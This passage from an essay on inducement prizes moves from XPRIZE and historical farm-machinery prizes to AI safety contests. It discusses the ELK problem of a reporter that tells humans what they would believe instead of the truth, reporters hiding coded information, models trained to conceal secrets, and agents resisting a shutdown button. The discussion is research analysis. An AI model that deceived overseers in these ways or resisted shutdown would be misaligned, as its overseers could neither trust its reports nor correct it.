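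High leverage isn't obviously good, either. Some of the $70 million that the losing teams spent trained engineers and tested ideas, and some of it duplicated other teams' work. A sponsor who knew that Rutan's team would succeed could have given it $30 million and spared everyone else the expense. The sponsor didn't know, and the prize let it avoid choosing a team, but society still bore the cost of finding one that could succeed.

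The leverage ratio even improves when a competition fails. If nobody wins, the sponsor pays no purse, so any private spending makes the ratio infinite.

XPRIZE's claims about the industry that followed are even weaker. On an older page, the foundation credits the prize with launching a $2 billion private space industry. On its current page, it values the industry at $469 billion in one place and $496 billion in another, and says the win sparked companies such as SpaceX and Blue Origin. Both companies existed before SpaceShipOne won. The prize may have encouraged investors and regulators to take private spaceflight seriously, but that would not make it responsible for the whole industry.

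### Goals that are harder to check

DARPA's driverless-car competitions had a goal almost as exact as the Ansari prize's, and the agency ran the test itself. In 2004 it offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to complete a desert course within a time limit. It cut 104 applicants to 15 finalists after reading their technical papers, watching videos and visiting their workshops. None of the 15 completed the course. The agency doubled the prize and repeated the competition the next year, when Stanford won from a field of 195 applicants and 23 finalists.

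DARPA withheld the exact route until shortly before the start, so teams could not program their cars for that particular course, which made the race a better test of driving ability. In 2007 the agency moved to an urban course and split $3.5 million among the top three teams. The cars now had to deal safely with other vehicles, so officials had to judge how they drove as well as how long they took.

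DARPA could accept a year in which nobody won, because the failure took a day to observe and the next attempt was only about a year and a half away. The competition also brought together people who stayed in the field. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, later helped start the Google project that became Waymo. But the prizes were hardly a test of what a prize can do alone because, as Kay notes, they were only a small share of DARPA's research on autonomous vehicles, and teams could use technology that the government had already funded.

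A precisely defined goal may still be out of reach. The Google Lunar XPRIZE opened in 2007 with $30 million in total prizes. Discover reported that up to $25 million would go to a team that landed a robot on the Moon, drove it 500 metres and sent back pictures and data, which would have given the judges their evidence. XPRIZE extended the deadline. Five teams were still competing when it set a final date of 31 March 2018, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal, but none claimed the prize before it expired.

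XPRIZE kept the prize money, and the teams bore the losses. It isn't clear from the outcome whether the prize was too small, the deadline too early or the goal too hard. A drawback of extending a deadline is that it helps teams already competing, when others may have stayed out because they believed the original date.

The Wildfire prize shows how a sponsor can test a messier task. At its launch in 2023, one track asked teams to find and put out a dangerous fire within ten minutes, anywhere in a test area of 1,000 square kilometres, without human control and without disturbing decoy fires. The other asked them to detect fires from space quickly and with few false alarms. Organisers can measure performance by lighting a fire, timing the response and counting mistakes. Without the decoys, a system that attacked every source of heat might pass. XPRIZE (2026) named the awardees of the $11 million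 competition on 23 September 2026.

XPRIZE's $100 million carbon removal competition, funded by the Musk Foundation, was harder to judge. It asked finalists to remove 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year, estimate their costs at a scale of a million tonnes, and show how they could reach billions. The judges could audit the 1,000 tonnes with some effort, but the cost estimates and the plans for reaching billions were forecasts. Innovation Toronto's *Competitions spur creativity and promise tangible results* lists $1 million milestone awards to 15 teams and a $50 million grand prize. The milestone awards helped teams that could not have waited four years for payment.

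Mati Carbon won the grand prize in 2025 by spreading crushed rock on small farms in India, where it reacts with carbon dioxide and water. The company can't weigh the captured carbon directly and has to estimate it from soil and water samples, so the judges had to assess the measuring method as well as the result. Judging AI safety research is more like this than like timing a car across a desert.

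The Progressive Automotive XPRIZE also combined measurement with judgement. It offered $10 million for an "affordable, desirable, production-capable" car that could travel the equivalent of 100 miles on a gallon of petrol. Engineers can measure fuel use on a track but not whether people will want the car, so the organisers required business plans. Autoblog's *What Did The X-Prize Achieve?* (2010) reports that commercial and safety requirements eliminated quite a few of the 136 vehicles entered by 111 teams.

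In *Grand Innovation Prizes*, Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) compared this competition's goals, design and performance with economic theory. They found that theorists had oversimplified prizes. Writing the specification was complicated, patents mattered to entrants in ways the models did not capture, and theorists had largely ignored the work of governing a competition once it was under way. Entrants could also easily improve their business plans without improving their cars.

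### A century of prizes for farm machinery

Case histories of famous prizes cannot show what would have happened without the prizes. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) is the best attempt to find out. It uses the records of the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held an annual show with prizes for farm machinery. Between 1839 and 1939, inventors submitted 15,032 entries and the society made 1,986 awards.

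The society's engineers tried reaping machines on working farms and built an instrument to measure the force needed to pull a plough. From 1847 the society kept the public out until the judges had finished, partly to prevent cheating. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because none worked well enough, and they awarded it the following year to an improved one. The trials were expensive, at around £2,000 a year in 1878, and leverage figures usually leave out the cost of running the competition.

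The society announced its prizes a year ahead, and their value varied between types of machinery. The economists divided the machines into twelve categories and estimated an equation of the form

expected entries = exp(γ₁ × log(prize money) + γ₂ × medals + other effects)

The other effects control for categories that were always popular, years that were unusually busy, and gradual trends within each category, leaving the difference that an announced prize made. Doubling the prize money raised entries by about 7%, and an extra medal raised them by 12%. Doubling the number of cash prizes, at the same average value, raised entries by 23%. Raising the average value had no useful effect.

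More prizes would be expected to attract more entries, so the economists also counted British patents in each category, including those of inventors who never came to the show. They paid special attention to the years 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its prizes between three broad groups of machinery on a fixed schedule. In other years, the society might have favoured fields in which invention was already speeding up, which would have made the prizes seem to cause patents that were coming anyway.

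During the rotation, an extra medal was associated with about 8% more patents, and a gold medal with 12% to 16% more. Doubling the prize money was associated with an increase of less than 1%. An extra medal was also associated with 18% more patents valuable enough for their owners to pay a £50 renewal fee, though this estimate weakened once the economists controlled for cash prizes.

The estimates show a statistically clear effect of money or medals on patents only during the rotation, not over the full century or from 1853 to 1880. This is odd, because any bias from fashionable fields should have made the estimates for those periods too high. The economists suggest that longer notice during the rotation may have given inventors time to respond. But the main finding comes from a short period, and the estimates for gold medals depend on very few cases, since the society's surviving schedules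 list only 16.

The prizes may also have moved inventors from one machine to another without producing more invention overall. In their working paper, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas found no sign that inventors switched categories to follow the prizes, and said that redirection could not explain the increase. In the published article (2012), they wrote that redirection explains part of it. They also acknowledge that inventors could have delayed work to match the schedule, or patented more ideas because a public show made copying easier.

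### When inventors preferred patents

Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, reached a much more negative conclusion about another British institution, the Royal Society of Arts. From 1754 to 1782, the Society proposed nearly 6,000 prizes and paid only about a third of them. Khan compared a random sample of around 2,500 awards made between 1754 and 1850 with patent records and biographical information about the inventors.

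The society refused to reward patented inventions, so anyone with a very profitable idea had good reason to patent it and ignore the prizes. This left the society with the less valuable ideas. Khan finds that prizes tended to be less common in the fields where important discoveries followed. The society itself eventually judged its efforts futile and began lobbying for better patent laws.

Its committees also struggled to choose goals and check results. In 1795 they were offering prizes for spinning wheels, decades after machines had taken over spinning. In 1760 they offered a prize for a method of making a dye called Turkey red and paid a winner, but the method didn't work. They renewed the offer and paid again in 1764 for a method that didn't achieve what they wanted either. In an earlier paper, *Inventing in the Shadow of the Patent System* (2014), Khan found that prizes at nineteenth-century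 American industrial fairs were largely unpredictable and unrelated to commercial success.

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The agricultural society let inventors win a prize and hold a patent, so a good inventor gave up nothing by entering. It also tested the machines in the field. The Royal Society of Arts made inventors choose between a prize and a patent, and often relied on the opinions of committees. Prizes seem to have worked better when winners kept their rights and judges could watch the invention work, though two societies are too few to prove this, and they differed in other ways.

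### Where the histories and the statistics disagree

Accounts of prizes usually start from a success and work backwards. The Ansari XPRIZE and the DARPA races are familiar because somebody won them and an industry followed. Historians disagree even about the best-known old example, Britain's 1714 prize for finding longitude at sea. Brunt and colleagues say the clockmaker John Harrison received part of the money after a bitter dispute, whereas Khan says the prize was never paid.

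The statistical evidence is sparse and points to smaller effects. Williams, in *Innovation inducement prizes*, reviewed the research and called for more careful evaluation. Rethink Priorities later found only one study, the one on farm machinery competitions, that established a causal effect of inducement prizes on innovation, measured by patents. Its review also cites an earlier search for rigorous studies of large modern prizes, which found none that measured effects beyond the winning solution. The enthusiastic claims about XPRIZE therefore rest on case histories.

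Patent counts would miss a change in what investors think is possible, or a group of engineers who met at a race and later worked together. If the Ansari prize mainly made private spaceflight respectable, no regression on patents would detect that effect. But it is easy to credit a prize with changing attitudes after any success, and the historians who do so have rarely checked for similar changes in fields that had no prize.

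The XPRIZE story might suggest that a large purse gets results, but the data on farm prizes suggest that the number of awards and their prestige matter more than their value. Rethink Priorities recommends putting less effort into very large purses and more into prestige and publicity, but this goes too far for expensive work. The average agricultural prize was worth about a third of the price of one winning machine, and a medal helped the maker sell many more. SpaceShipOne cost $30 million before it had carried a paying customer, and it needed a billionaire to finance it. Medals work best for inventors who can already afford to do the work and have something to sell afterwards, and many AI safety researchers have neither advantage.

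## Alignment contests decided by expert judges

AI safety contests have mostly asked for written ideas, which avoids the expense of building anything. Entrants can work in their spare time, and the sponsor needs judges who can tell good ideas from bad ones. The best-known of these contests ran in early 2022, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, offered prizes for progress on a single problem.

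### The vault and the diamond

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary building called the SmartVault. The vault holds a diamond and has too many sensors and anti-theft devices for its owner to operate, so an AI system runs them.

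The main part of that system is a predictor, which takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The system then searches through many sequences for one whose forecast looks good to people. But the forecast looks equally good whether the actions stop the thief or replace the diamond with a convincing fake.

If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because someone has tampered with it, its calculations must take the tampering into account. The obvious plan is to add a second part, called the reporter, which reads those calculations and answers questions in ordinary language.

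People can train the reporter only on cases they can check, such as clumsy break-ins where any tampering is obvious, and must hope that its answers will stay true when the plans become too complicated to follow. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both pass this training. The direct translator puts the predictor's information into human terms, while the human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. If a thief took the diamond and altered the video to show it still in the room, the direct translator would report that it was gone and the human simulator would report that it was still there.

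| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture perfectly | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first two, so both reporters get a perfect score. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator scores higher than the honest direct translator because it copies their mistakes.

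### Turning the problem into something a sponsor could pay for

A prize for solving Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) would have been hard to judge, because a model trained to report what an AI knows could pass every test while answering falsely only about thefts that humans can't detect. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set a lower bar and paid for proposals that forced its own researchers to think of a new objection.

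Those researchers already worked by playing a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a situation where the method would produce a dishonest reporter. To win the round, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. The breaker doesn't have to argue that the situation is likely, because one coherent case is enough to reject the method.

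Christiano and colleagues defend this strict standard by arguing that a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another. They also think the standard speeds up research, since a researcher can work through a simplified case on paper without waiting for an experiment.

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists nine features of a hard case that every entry had to handle. In one, translating the predictor's knowledge takes far more computation than imitating a human. In another, the undetectable tampering has nothing recognisable in common with the detectable kind. An entry that handled all nine would win $5,000, even if the judges then found a tenth that defeated it. The $50,000 prize was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or could be defeated only with a new idea. ARC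 offered intermediate prizes for promising ideas it already knew, for new counterexamples and for clarifying the problem.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged entries to its Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) prize by whether refuting them required a new argument. This was a clever criterion because judges could apply it fairly quickly, even though nobody could check whether an entry solved ELK. It let ARC pay for an entry it already knew to be wrong, whereas the Ansari XPRIZE had no award for failed flights that taught something useful.

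The requirements could also grow during the contest, because new entries had to answer any counterexample ARC had already posted in the comments. An entrant who spent another two weeks polishing an idea might therefore find that it no longer qualified. ARC partly made up for this by offering to look at rough outlines and say whether they were on track. It warned entrants that the rules were not fully precise and that it would award the prizes at its discretion.

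### A winning idea and how the judges broke it

One successful approach starts with a robber who puts up a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the room with the diamond in it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* credits this approach to Sam Marks alone. Marks had already received $20,000, the largest award of the first round.

Suppose the robber makes ten attempts. The screen takes one second to go up on the first, and then half as long on each attempt as on the one before. The camera catches the screen on its way up in the first nine attempts. On the tenth, the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames, so a person watching sees nothing wrong.

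Hardly anything in the room differs between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so the direct translator gives much the same answers about both. The human simulator reports the diamond missing nine times and then abruptly reports it safe. A reporter whose answers jump when the world has barely changed is therefore suspicious, and training could penalise the jumps. One version would choose the reporter r that minimises

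errors on checked questions + λ × average of |r(z) − r(z′)|

where z and z′ are two internal states of the predictor that lie close together, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Both reporters make no errors on the checked questions, so the penalty decides between them.

The judges' counterexample was a predictor that stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" into one of them barely alters the predictor's internal state, but it can change the description of the diamond from safe to stolen. The direct translator's answers therefore jump abruptly, a human simulator's can easily be smoother, and the penalty favors the wrong reporter.

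The natural fix is to make the predictor store its knowledge more smoothly. ARC's researchers doubted that a smooth representation always exists. They also pointed out that a tiny change in a ball's momentum can cause an abrupt change in its position a few seconds later, so a penalty meant to enforce smoothness can have the same problem. They knew of no version of the penalty that avoided these problems.

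Nobody showed that any real predictor represents the world as sentences, and the rules didn't require anyone to. Judging therefore took little work, and good writing couldn't easily rescue a weak proposal, because a single case where it failed was enough to reject it. But this standard tested whether a method could be guaranteed to work. A funder looking for methods that usually work on the systems companies build might have wanted to keep many of the ideas that ARC found counterexamples to.

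The approach with the most winners shows how much still depended on the judges' opinions. Sixteen individuals or teams proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers are useful to another AI. One version, *ELK contest submission route understanding through the human* by Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, requires the system to predict the video from the reporter's answers alone. A human simulator leaves out whatever people would miss, so its answers should lead to worse predictions in difficult cases.

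The reporter could pass information in code by varying the wording of its answers or by answering arbitrarily where people are unsure. Krakovna and colleagues suggested penalising long or unpredictable answers, but accepted that this does not deal with every kind of code.

ARC gave an honourable mention worth $1,000 to an entry that a simple code could defeat, because it thought such codes are essentially always available. An entry that blocked the simple codes and could be defeated only by a subtler one, hidden in the reporter's choice among equally plausible accounts of the world, won a full prize of at least $5,000. ARC awarded the larger prize because the subtler code required a further pessimistic assumption. For some entries of another kind, ARC found it unclear whether the counterexample was new, because it had the same structure as one in the original report.

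### The results

ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000, so ARC did not think any entry met its standard for an important new idea.

The prize money averaged about $1,390 across all the proposals. An average entrant who valued their time at $50 an hour could have spent about 28 hours and broken even, by the entry condition in the first section. That is probably enough time to read a long technical report and write up an idea, but not to do much research.

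The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC. Most explored approaches it had already considered, but several contained arguments or tricks it had not seen before. Entrants also arrived at the same ideas more often than ARC had expected.

ARC paid many people for variations on one idea, which was a mediocre result as a way of getting new ideas. But ARC had announced that helping people start contributing was a major purpose of the contest, and the result was more encouraging on that count, because a newcomer who independently reaches the experts' position has understood the problem. The results came out too soon to show how many entrants stayed in the field.

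The organisers admitted to many fuzzy decisions, to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and to mistakes they had no time to correct. Under the Alignment Research Center's results post, one entrant objected that nobody had produced a counterexample to one of their proposals. An organiser replied with one, then admitted to having misremembered the proposal, and later realised that the two of them had been discussing different submissions. The exchange ended with an outline of a counterexample that the organiser did not yet consider a formal description. Although both were capable and arguing in good faith, they needed a long correspondence to establish what the entry proposed.

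The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also had to deal with conflicts of interest and shared credit. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* explains that ARC judged Holden Karnofsky's entries to be worth $15,000 but paid nothing for them because he sat on its board. The winner of a small prize for earlier work wrote under ARC's announcement that another researcher's comment had helped to prompt the idea. The winner estimated that they would have been about half as likely to have the idea without that comment, and asked ARC to give the other researcher a quarter of the money.

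### ELK since the contest

After the contest, Mark Xu of ARC put the chance of a full worst-case solution at about one in three and thought nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick. One reader objected that requiring a method to work for every possible model excluded the most promising directions, since training data never determine a model completely.

Researchers have since made that worry precise. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider an agent that answers a question about some fact Y. The honest answer is the value y that maximises

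P(Y = y | what the agent observes), according to the agent's own beliefs

An evaluation simulator, their more general name for the human simulator, gives the value that maximises

P(Y = y | what the evaluator observes)

They prove two results about ideally capable agents, which choose the best available policy however circumstances change. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the agent can learn the pattern of those mistakes, the agent is certain to become an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. For example, an agent trained on correctly labelled computer code might learn to spot faulty code, or it might learn to predict what a human engineer would say. These two agents would behave differently only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

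The second result applies to any training strategy that does not favor one agent over another when both are equally capable. It supports ARC's suspicion, stated in the contest rules, that better data would not be enough and that a solution would probably have to examine the inside of the model.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that training might produce a dishonest agent, not how likely that is, and it does not rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the agent divide the world into the same set of variables. That assumption excludes the mismatch between human and machine concepts that ARC used to build all its counterexamples, so the contest's version of the problem is harder than the one they study. They offer no solution to either version.

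Experimenters have made more progress by choosing cases in which they know the answer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. They then tested which techniques helped an auditor guess the secret. The best ones involved writing the opening words of a reply and letting the model continue, which requires no access to the model's internals.

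Cywiński and colleagues planted secrets in models and released the models as a public benchmark. A sponsor could easily pay for results on it, because nobody would dispute what the secrets were. But a planted secret that researchers can state in a sentence may be much easier to extract than knowledge for which people have no concepts.

Methods that look inside models face a similar limit. In *MechELK* (2026), researchers identified hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. They could calculate that figure only for questions whose answers they already knew, but ELK matters most for questions that people cannot answer. Several earlier methods trained a separate system to interpret the model's internal activity, while *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to reveal what the model knows.

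At least one recent method closely resembles an idea for which ARC had found a hypothetical counterexample. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a model on judgements from a range of weaker and stronger evaluators, so that users can later ask for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. Some contest entrants had also proposed extrapolating from weaker evaluators to stronger ones, and ARC considered labelling each judgement with its evaluator's strength. It objected that the model might learn to imitate evaluators of every strength in the data, then behave badly when asked for a strength that wasn't there. Even if this objection is correct, the method may still help with present systems.

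### The AI Alignment Awards

In late 2022 another contest, the AI Alignment Awards, used money from the foundation Open Philanthropy to reward essays on two broader problems, goal misgeneralisation and corrigibility. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system remains capable in new situations but pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. A corrigible system accepts correction, and the contest focused on whether people could switch a system off.

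The organisers advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but expected most to be between $1,000 and $20,000. They aimed the contest mainly at newcomers and said they were unsure how useful it would be. Entrants could propose a solution, define the problem better or point out a new difficulty. Entries were to be about 500 words, with supplementary material.

An early version of the rules, quoted by a reader, gave a quarter of the marks for understanding the problem, half for explaining how the proposal addressed it or otherwise advanced the science, and a quarter for explaining the proposal's limitations. No part of the score depended directly on whether the proposal worked.

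In July 2023 the AI Alignment Awards announced seven winners from 118 submissions, with prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 totalling $61,000, and five honourable mentions of $1,000 each. As in the ELK contest, the judges rewarded understanding of the problem. One $11,000 award went to Thane Ruthenis for a mathematical framework that the judge John Wentworth praised for its grasp of the issue, though he said the proposal itself was not particularly promising.

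Ethan Perez and three colleagues won $6,000 for using language models to write tests of other language models. Perez had advised the contest, and the organisers divided the money among the other three. The team had produced 154 sets of test questions and found, among other things, that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. A share of $6,000 seems too little to have motivated so much work, so the award probably led to little additional research.

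Elliott Thornley won the largest prize for two theorems about shutting down AI agents. Roughly, they show that under certain conditions, more useful agents will try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button in more situations. Thornley proposed dropping one of these conditions, completeness, which assumes that an agent either ranks two options or is exactly indifferent between them. The proposed agent would have no preference about when someone presses the button, even if one of the alternatives became slightly better. Thornley proved the theorems but described the method of training such an agent as speculative.

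Maximilian Snyder received $11,000 for a shorter impossibility proof. It concerns two sensible-looking rules for an agent that is supposed to be indifferent to being shut down:

- If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher average value.
- If one action is better than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.

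Four actions with made-up values show how the rules conflict.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| B | 90% | 2 | 4 | 2.2 |
| C | 10% | 1 | 3 | 2.8 |
| D | 10% | 4 | 2 | 2.2 |

The agent prefers A to B under the first rule, and under the second it prefers B to C, which is worse in both columns. It also prefers C to D under the first rule and D to A under the second. These preferences form a cycle, so no agent with coherent preferences can follow both rules.

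Anyone can check Snyder's impossibility proof in a few minutes without trusting the judges. Impossibility proofs are therefore among the easiest results in alignment theory to verify, but a panel still has to decide whether a correct one is worth $11,000 or nothing. Nate Soares, one of the judges, predicted that Snyder's would be useful for analysing other proposals.

### Who should judge

The panel drew complaints soon after the contest opened. The announced judges were Soares, Wentworth, Richard Ngo and Lauro Langosco. One reader, who admired Ngo's work, counted one first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference among the four. The reader thought an outsider would conclude that the alignment community had plenty of money but could not find one senior machine-learning researcher to take its ideas seriously. Sam Bowman, who was helping to run a different contest, agreed that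 large sums, subjective criteria and an insular panel would look suspicious to established researchers, even if the judging was fair.

The organisers replied that they had picked judges from the few people who had thought hard about these two problems, and that established researchers were not their main audience. They agreed that precise criteria and a more varied panel are better, other things being equal, but thought many core problems in alignment were not yet defined well enough for quantitative grading.

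That reply is reasonable, but accepting it means accepting that the first of the five premises, that the funder can state a target, did not hold. When a judge is assessing promise, outsiders have little to go on except the judge's reputation, which hardly matters when the judge is reading out a spacecraft's altitude. The farm-machinery prizes suggest that prestige can attract inventors more than money does, and a contest can't offer machine-learning researchers much prestige if their colleagues have never heard of the panel.

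ARC's judges were at least as close-knit, since they worked for the organisation that set the problem and paid the prizes. But outsiders could challenge their decisions more easily, because ARC published a counterexample for each main family of proposals. An entrant who thought a counterexample was mistaken could say exactly where, which is much harder to do with a low mark for "understanding".

A panel's outlook can also affect which problems it considers open. One researcher who had worked on corrigibility complained that this was an essay contest, and associated Soares and Wentworth with the minority view that alignment requires a scientific revolution. The researcher also considered the technical side of corrigibility mostly solved, citing several mathematical papers. The panel later gave its top prize to Thornley, whose theorems suggest that the shutdown problem is difficult for a wider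 class of agents than earlier work had shown. Both positions could be right, since the methods in those papers may drop one of Thornley's conditions. But if a sponsor had offered a large reward for corrigibility, experts would have disagreed about whether someone had already earned it. The jury that Delaney imagines declaring alignment solved would have to settle many such disputes.

Together the two contests paid about $340,000 for 315 entries. They produced partial ideas, a useful catalogue of ways those ideas fail, and a few theorems. They also drew some outside attention to the problems. For example, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explained ELK to general readers. Neither contest produced a training method that anyone has verified as a solution. The sponsors kept the larger sums they had offered for exceptional work, as pull funding is supposed to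 allow. But scarce experts still had to read the entries, and the $340,000 doesn't include their time.

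## Safety contests scored by a test

Organisers of a scored contest use a test to choose the winners. They may argue for months about what to measure, but once they settle on a test, they don't need experts to judge each entry. The hard part is designing a test that entrants can't easily game.

The ARC Prize, which has no connection with the Alignment Research Center, is among the largest recent contests scored by a test. It rewards capability rather than safety, as it aims to speed up work on AI that can reason about unfamiliar problems, but a safety contest scored by a test would need much of the same infrastructure.

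### Hidden questions and a fixed budget

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule. People find them fairly easy, and two testers scored 97% and 98% on the original hidden set.

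*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that offered $600,000 to the first team to solve 85% of 100 puzzles. The puzzles were hidden from contestants, which is called a held-out test. If they were public, a team could store the answers or, without meaning to cheat, keep adjusting its program until it happened to suit those 100 puzzles. Each entry ran for less than 12 hours, without internet access, on a machine with a single graphics chip, which is about $10 worth of computing.

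The computing limit did much to ensure that the prize rewarded efficient methods. One approach in 2024 had a language model write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and keep the ones that fitted the examples. Chollet and colleagues estimated that this approach could reach 85% by writing about 100 million programs per puzzle, at a cost of millions of dollars. Without the limit, a rich company could have spent that much for the publicity instead of finding a more efficient method.

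In 2024, 1,430 teams submitted 17,789 entries. The rules required teams to publish their code, and a team called MindsAI, which scored 55.5%, chose not to. The best eligible score was therefore 53.5%. Nobody won the $600,000.

A hidden test becomes less reliable when contestants can enter repeatedly. A program that can solve 80% of all puzzles of a certain kind has about a 10% chance of scoring 85% or more by luck on a test of 120 puzzles. If a team enters ten equally good versions, and luck affects each one independently, the chance that at least one reaches 85% is about two-thirds. The true risk is smaller because real versions of a program tend to fail on the same puzzles, but the risk is still a good reason to keep practice scores separate from final ones. Under the 2025 rules, ARC Prize used one hidden set for the standings during the contest and another for the final ranking. Teams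 also had to share their solutions before they saw their final scores.

The K Prize is a contest for AI systems that write code. Konwinski (2025), in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, promised $1 million to the first open-source system to score above 90%. The contest began collecting its test questions only after 616 teams had entered, so the questions could not leak before then. A safety contest could copy this method only where new cases with checkable answers keep appearing.

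People can know what kind of questions a test contains even when the questions themselves are private. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model's knowledge of the subject can then raise its score, which is a subtler form of contamination than leaked questions.

### After the 85% mark fell

The organisers introduced harder puzzles in 2025, and scores fell before they rose.

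| Year | Puzzles | Teams | Best eligible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | 24.03% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 8,466, including a second contest | 91.25% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams had passed 85% when the organisers announced the results on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen came first.

It is hard to say how much of this progress the prize caused, because AI was also improving quickly outside the contest. By late 2025, a commercial model with extra software around it had already solved 54% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $31 each, while that year's winning contest entry cost 20 cents a puzzle. The contest may have contributed less to creating the ability than to making it cheaper and public.

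The 2026 contest also relied on judges more than its 85% target suggests. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the $275,000 Grand Prize would go to the best written account of a solution, marked from 0 to 5 on six criteria. Under the rules, a separate $150,000 bonus would go to the first eligible solution to reach 85%, but Faisal reports that all four teams shared it. ARC Prize had reserved the right to make more or fewer awards, and sharing may have been fairer to teams that finished close together. But a team that had counted on $150,000 would get only $37,500 from an equal split, so this discretion makes it harder for teams to decide whether to enter.

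A newer contest uses interactive games instead of static puzzles and offers $700,000 for a perfect score. The best entry in 2026 reached 72.56%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 100% on the games, but it could not have won because contestants must publish their code and run it without internet access. It reached that score only with software that carried its reasoning from one move to the next, and it scored 70.3% in the organisers' standard set-up. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar jump for an earlier model. A funder that pays for a score therefore has to specify both the model and the software around it.

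### Tasks that defeated larger models

Larger language models usually perform better. In 2022, Ethan Perez, Sam Bowman and others launched the Inverse Scaling Prize, which offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger models did worse. Such tasks might expose faults that would become more serious as models grew.

Contestants submitted sets of test questions, and the organisers ran them on models of increasing size to measure whether performance fell. These included held-out private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which contestants could not try. A panel then judged how much any decline mattered.

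In one winning task, models had to end a famous saying with a different word. When told to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", larger models were more likely than smaller ones to write "fonder", because they had memorized the saying better.

The contest drew just under 100 entries. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000, for a total of $55,000, and the organisers gave no first or second prizes.

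Later in 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tried the eleven winning tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computation. Performance still fell steadily as models grew on only four of the tasks. On six others, it fell at first and then recovered. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4 reversed the decline on one of the winning tasks, which asked whether a bet had been wise regardless of how it turned out.

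The organisers had measured the models of 2022 correctly, but anyone worried about future systems wanted to know whether the faults would last. A sponsor could test this more important claim by holding back part of each award until the next generation of models arrives, though contestants would have to wait for the rest of their money.

### Paying for the measuring instrument

Unlike the other contests, SafeBench awarded prizes for benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that other people can use to compare AI systems. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, ran it with money from Schmidt Sciences. A good benchmark could provide the specification for a later prize.

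The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that nearly 100 entries competed for $250,000. Three benchmarks won $50,000 each and five won $20,000 each. The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easily others could evaluate the results. The benchmarks were meant to replace opinion with measurement, but experts still chose the winners by opinion, as in the essay contests.

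Some winners found users quickly. Cybench, a set of forty professional-level hacking exercises, helped the American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic evaluate models before it won. This use is better evidence of its value than a panel's praise, but it also suggests that the work might have been done without a prize. The Center for AI Safety's *$250K in Prizes* invited researchers to submit papers they had already written, as long as they were published after the contest opened. With nearly 100 entries, the prize money averaged only about $2,500 per entry, very little for building a large benchmark.

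The rules required entries to separate safety from general capability, so that progress on a benchmark wouldn't just mean more powerful models. Even so, a funder can't simply pay for high scores on a winning benchmark. A high score on Cybench, for example, shows that a model is good at hacking, which is useful to know before releasing it but isn't what a safety funder would want to reward.

### A hidden trigger with a known answer

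In red-teaming contests, people compete to make AI models break their rules. The company Gray Swan offered $300,000 for this in October 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. An earlier $40,000 Gray Swan contest combined fixed awards with a $3,000 pool per model for successful entrants to share.

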